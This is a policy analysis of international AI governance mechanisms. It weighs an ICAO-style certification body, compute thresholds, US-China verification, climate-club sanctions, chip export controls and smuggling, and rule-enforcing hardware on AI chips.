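The clearest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the European Union has a similar rule. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest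 markets therefore has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

ICAO also helps states that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there until the country had resolved the safety concern. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that don't meet International Maritime Organization standards. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

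Trager and colleagues cite two encouraging trends, but neither is strong evidence for certification. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that fall. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but this doesn't measure FATF's effect on money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to assess.

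Aviation is also an easier problem. When the United States bars an unsafe airline, it protects its own passengers and airspace, so it has good reason to act even if no other country does. Barring an uncertified AI product protects it less, because the model still exists and an accident with it abroad could still cause harm in the United States. Unsafe airliners also give a country little strategic advantage. Aviation shows that audits backed by market access can change how governments regulate, but it offers little evidence about whether states would enforce such a system when second-order free-riding is a serious temptation.

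### The 10^24 threshold in 2026

Trager and colleagues gave the threshold of 10^24 FLOP only as an example and expected regulators to adjust it. It was low even in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the threshold, and that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold. At the chip speed Shavit assumes, a data centre with 1,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 12 days.

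The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is now far below the frontier, but that alone doesn't mean regulators should raise it, because it may still cover models as capable as those that prompted the proposal. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate has held, 10^24 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 4.5 × 10^25 in 2023, roughly twice what GPT-4 used. Whether models at that level need a licence depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of capability or from whichever models are newest.

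*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using capability tests to decide when to change a compute threshold. Regulators would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. The paper points out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. The IAIO might find this harder because its members would have to agree to give it similar powers.

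### Borders, armies and rival interests

Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development, though they note that there are ways to track where digital files come from. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not a download. An import ban would probably work reasonably well against companies that sell openly, since few banks or carmakers would break the law to use a cheaper model. It would do little to stop people from downloading a model's weights for free, and inspecting a car would not reveal that its designers had used an uncertified model. The ban on chip exports is therefore likely to be more effective than the import ban. Even so, a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a breakout may accept the lost trade.

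The certification scheme also exempts AI systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. This is a serious gap in an agreement meant to stop breakouts, because a government could move a forbidden training run into its defence ministry and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that private companies were building most frontier models, that arms control is slow, and that civilian rules would provide experience for later military ones. They cite estimates from the *AI Index Report 2023* that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American companies invested about $47 billion. This is a good argument for starting with civilian AI, but it doesn't close the loophole. A register of all AI chips, which Trager and colleagues include as an option, would help.

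The great powers may also disagree about the goal. They broadly agreed on it in nuclear non-proliferation and aviation, but in AI some might use the IAIO to learn about rivals' most advanced companies. One remedy is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. SCSP, a US think tank, proposes giving each state votes in proportion to the number of qualifying AI developers it hosts, and letting companies vote too. Such rules might persuade the leading countries to join, but would also make it harder to decertify those countries.

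Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that the United States or China would accept enforceable limits now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept outside access to model weights and training processes. Both designs are more plausible as ways for the two countries to restrain others, since they would both rather smaller states didn't acquire dangerous systems.

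### Secrecy and trust

The certification scheme's main advantage over an inspectorate is that it exposes less of what companies know. Trager and colleagues think international inspectors would probably spread the most advanced companies' methods, because safety checks would require deep access to how the systems work. They note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. In their scheme, the domestic regulator acts as a "firewall" by examining the companies, and the IAIO examines the regulator.

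The standards could still reveal some secrets. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, regulators should lower the licensing threshold, but explaining why would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles national intelligence. Only a few IAEA staff can see it, and states can share it in private briefings with the director general. They admit that this won't always be enough and that leading states may keep some information to themselves.

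But the firewall also hides what a rival most wants to see. If Washington suspects that Beijing is running a secret project, a report that China's regulator is competent will not reassure it, because the regulator answers to the government under suspicion. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, raises a similar problem with placing independent evaluators inside companies, which she says addresses safety within the lab but not between rival states. She concludes that an agreement should aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is rational. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The certification proposal doesn't fully answer this either, though it lets states assess foreign regulators themselves, as the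 US does in aviation.

Better technology could ease the trade-off between secrecy and assurance. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Shavit's vetted cluster, which outputs only a pass or a fail, would do something similar. If such methods worked on frontier training runs, China could let outsiders verify a run without giving them the model's weights, which would answer one of Chatham House's objections. The methods would still not show whether a state had hidden other chips.

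*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is about what both sides might accept. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers, and two of the 12, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, also worked on the certification proposal. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. It then examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, a claim that no run on a given set of chips exceeded 10^26 FLOP is specific enough to check, unlike a promise to develop AI safely.

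Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, what they call oversight-based verification relies on people with access, proof-based verification on technical proof of a claim, and infrastructure-based verification on monitoring chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues don't present any of these as ready for a treaty. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and companies. The most immediate step they discuss is research on verification tools that both sides can trust.

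Joint research is far less ambitious than an inspectorate or a trade regime, but it is closer to what the US and Chinese governments are discussing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating their AI dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even agreed red lines too ambitious for its next phase. Joint research wouldn't require either government to accept limits or admit inspectors. It could also give both governments tools they had already tested by the time they had to decide who should use them.

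## Using clubs, sanctions and export controls to make defection costly

Inspections alone won't bring reluctant states into an agreement, and most of the theory on what will comes from climate economics.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Suppose each unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to every country, and supplying x units costs x²/2. A country acting alone supplies 1 unit. Coalition members also count the benefit to each other, so in a coalition of four each supplies 4 units. Each member gets 16 from the coalition's restraint at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8. If one leaves, the other three cut back to 3 units each. The leaver gets 9 from them and 1 from its own unit, which costs 0.5, so it is better off leaving, with a net gain of 9.5. In a coalition of three, a member gains 4.5 whether it stays or leaves. In a coalition of two, staying is worth 2 and leaving 1.5, so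 neither member has a reason to leave.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus finds the same limit of two or three members among identical countries, however many there are and however severe the damage. Ten such countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues review three decades of similar models, in which stable coalitions typically have two to four members. Larger coalitions can form when countries differ, but mainly among countries that contribute little.

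These results assume that the other members carry on after one leaves. Grabisch and colleagues also describe models in which any departure ends the agreement, and in those models even a coalition of all countries can survive. It is reasonable to assume that an AI agreement would end if the United States or China left, but the other members could probably carry on without a mid-sized country.

### Nordhaus's tariff on outsiders

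Nordhaus's solution is a club, a group of states that share benefits among themselves and penalise outsiders. Members would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows his estimates for the United States if the target is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the other high-income countries have joined, in billions of dollars a year:

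| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion in trade gains the United States would get from imposing the tariff on the remaining outsiders. That gain would disappear if everyone joined. Even so, Nordhaus estimates that if the United States were the only outsider, a 2 percent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by not complying.

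He then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. With a $25 target carbon price, a 3 percent tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation. With a $100 target, even a 10 percent tariff didn't get every region to join. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to complying. The tariff was also a weaker threat because so few countries were charging it.

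The size of the penalty depends heavily on the model. Bourany (2024) uses a later model and finds that the best club has a $110 carbon tax and a 50 percent tariff, and that Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

Members have a reason to enforce his tariff because a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. Most AI penalties lack this advantage. A ban on chip sales, for example, costs the seller revenue, which brings back second-order free-riding. An AI agreement can also tolerate fewer holdouts. A climate club can do a lot of good without a few countries, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that one reckless project outside an AI agreement could undo everyone else's restraint.

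### Penalties that discourage joining

As with certification, the threat of exclusion is stronger when the club controls more of the market. If complying costs a state 4 units a year and its foreign trade in chips and AI services is worth 10 units a year, it will join only when the club controls more than 40 percent of that trade.

Members also risk being punished by mistake. Let E be the cost of exclusion, K the cost of complying, e the yearly chance that inspectors wrongly find a violation, and F the penalty for one. An honest state joins only if

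E > K + eF

Suppose exclusion costs a state 6, and inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant member 5 percent of the time. A penalty of 8 then adds an expected 0.4 to the cost of membership, and the state still joins. A penalty of 50 adds 2.5, which brings the total cost of membership above 6, so a state that would have complied stays out. A larger penalty deters cheating, but it can also keep out honest states unless exclusion becomes more costly or inspectors make fewer mistakes.

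Penalties for leaving involve a similar trade-off. Grabisch and colleagues find that charging countries that leave can enlarge the stable coalition. But a government that thinks it might need to leave will consider that charge before it signs.

### Evidence from existing treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in other areas, including the environment, human rights and security, mostly did not, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve them.

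This is limited support for including penalties in an AI treaty. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to comply with. An average over many kinds of treaties is also a weak guide to a treaty between military rivals.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging example. It banned members from trading these chemicals with non-members, and every UN member state eventually joined. Nordhaus cites a later review by Barrett, which found that very few treaties for global public goods achieve much and that the effective ones penalise outsiders. But the protocol also gave developing countries money and extra time, so it is hard to know how much the trade bans contributed. Industry also found substitutes, and no government expected the banned chemicals to provide a military advantage.

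A similar trade ban would work best on countries that import their AI chips, because they would have to join the agreement to keep their supply, just as countries that relied on imported refrigerants did. It would be much less effective against a country that can make its own chips.

### Two proposed clubs for AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI Technical Governance Team drafts a treaty for a club led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, in a monitored facility. In return, they could keep using their chips for permitted work and would get access to the coalition's computing clusters. Poorer members would also get technical help. Members would not sell chips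 or chipmaking equipment to outsiders and would ban imports of AI services from them.

If any state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. That member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council would review each action.

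This might work against a small country, but a military strike on the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Both would also be the council's first members, and any inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's unanimous agreement, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's intelligence efforts to check on the other.

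The draft also sets harsh terms for leaving. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state that never joined would lose access to new chips but keep the ones it had, although it would still risk an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The exit terms might therefore discourage the countries with the most chips from joining, and their membership matters most. Scher and colleagues accept that sanctions may not be enough to stop a state that leaves, since they did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

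*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower club, the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. They would first register each chip, then audit its chain of owners, then add security features, and only in the last phase withhold chips from states outside the scheme. Belfield argues that chips are a good source of leverage because new generations quickly make a stockpile obsolete.

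Scher and colleagues want China to help enforce the agreement, whereas Belfield thinks an agency of US allies that excludes China is more likely. A club of allies would be easier to start because its members control the chip supply chain. But China would be the main target of the penalty, and the club would have little leverage over it once China could make enough good chips itself. Belfield also expects complaints that the scheme unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have the technology and those that aren't, as critics say of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

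### Export controls in practice

In October 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It can do this because a few companies dominate chipmaking, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries. Belfield notes that many steps in chipmaking have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

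The US government loosened its chip export rules in the winter of 2025–26. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In January, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against licensing such sales with case-by-case review.

Export controls are also difficult to enforce. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting computing power elsewhere. The controls provide no way to do any of this. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand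 AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

At the chip speed Shavit assumes, 140,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days, and 10,000 could do it in about four months. These figures overstate the immediate danger because the smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners. But any that stayed unrecorded would be hidden computing capacity when an agreement began.

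Location checks could help enforce export controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that shuts down unless it can prove it is close to an approved server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply from the chip shows that it is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Scher and colleagues are sceptical of relying on remote checks for chips already in use, because owners could decline to install the necessary firmware.

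### Would compliance lift the controls?

One view is that export controls make a future agreement more feasible, because they give the United States something to offer and limit how many chips China could hide. The opposing view is that they push China to build its own chip industry and give it less reason to cooperate. Belfield accepts that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and algorithms that need less compute, but in 2024 he thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

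Both views could be right at different times. In the earlier example, the state lost 6 if it was excluded and 4 if it complied. If domestic chips replaced half of what it could no longer buy, it would lose only 3 from exclusion and would stop complying. The controls therefore lose value over time, and the United States would get more in return for lifting them before China found substitutes.

Export controls also work as a penalty for defection only if a country can end them by complying. The United States imposed its controls to hold back Chinese capabilities, and there is no AI agreement China could comply with to have them lifted. In December 2025, the United States offered China chips in exchange for revenue, without requiring any limit on AI. Beijing also has reason to doubt that compliance would keep the controls lifted, because the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran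 was complying with its nuclear deal.

Under Belfield's proposal, China would at least know what it had to do to buy chips. To make that offer credible, the United States would have to accept an outside body's finding that China had complied, and give up part of a lead it values. At present, the export controls are better seen as leverage for reaching a future agreement than as a way to enforce one.

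Lifting export controls also carries a risk, because if China had more chips, other parties would have less time to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues' approach would allow China to buy chips only for monitored facilities, which reduces this risk. China could then use the chips commercially without adding to any hidden stock, but it could still take control of those facilities if it decided to break the agreement openly.

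### Chips that enforce the rules

Neither inspections nor sanctions can stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences of racing openly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would block prohibited computations.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model. Only an agreed group of states could change the rules, by jointly signing an update. A chip that missed its regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working. A state that wanted to break the agreement would have to defeat the security or build chips without these controls.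 Building new chips would be slow, so other states would have time to respond.

The same device could instead just verify what a chip has done, leaving states to respond to violations themselves. Aarne and Petrie see two ways this could fail. If breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive lead, its rivals would respond too late. And if the agreement collapsed, every state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for work the agreement had forbidden, which could start a very fast race.

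Even so, they conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and a race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If the first state to defect wins with probability v, neither side defects as long as

W × (1 − d) × v < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if v is below 0.74. With W = 2, v must be below 0.56. Verification keeps v close to one-half because the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a violation. With built-in rules, a state that secretly found a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and then refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's. Aarne and Petrie didn't think a decisive breach within hours was plausible in 2025, and the windows in Gan's example last for months, which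 also favours verification.

The model makes agreements look more stable than they are because it treats losing the race as just as bad as a catastrophe, although most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. It also implies that a clear leader might not join. With W = 1.5, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent.

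The hardware doesn't exist yet either. Ansari reports that on-chip compute meters, one of the necessary parts, have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Older chips would remain outside the system. Factories would also need close supervision, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model. If inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but only about a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100.

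Some rules are also impossible to check on the chip. Nothing on a chip used to search for software flaws shows whether its owner plans to fix them or exploit them. And states would have to agree on who signs the updates. If every major power had a veto, any one of them could let everyone's chips expire, but without a veto, each would worry about being outvoted on rules for its own AI industry.

Scher and colleagues mention cruder options, such as the United States and China installing kill switches in each other's data centres, or putting important facilities in third countries that could seize them if either side left the agreement. These might be possible sooner than rule-enforcing chips, but each government would have to give its main rival or a third country the power to shut down much of its AI industry, a far greater concession than admitting inspectors.
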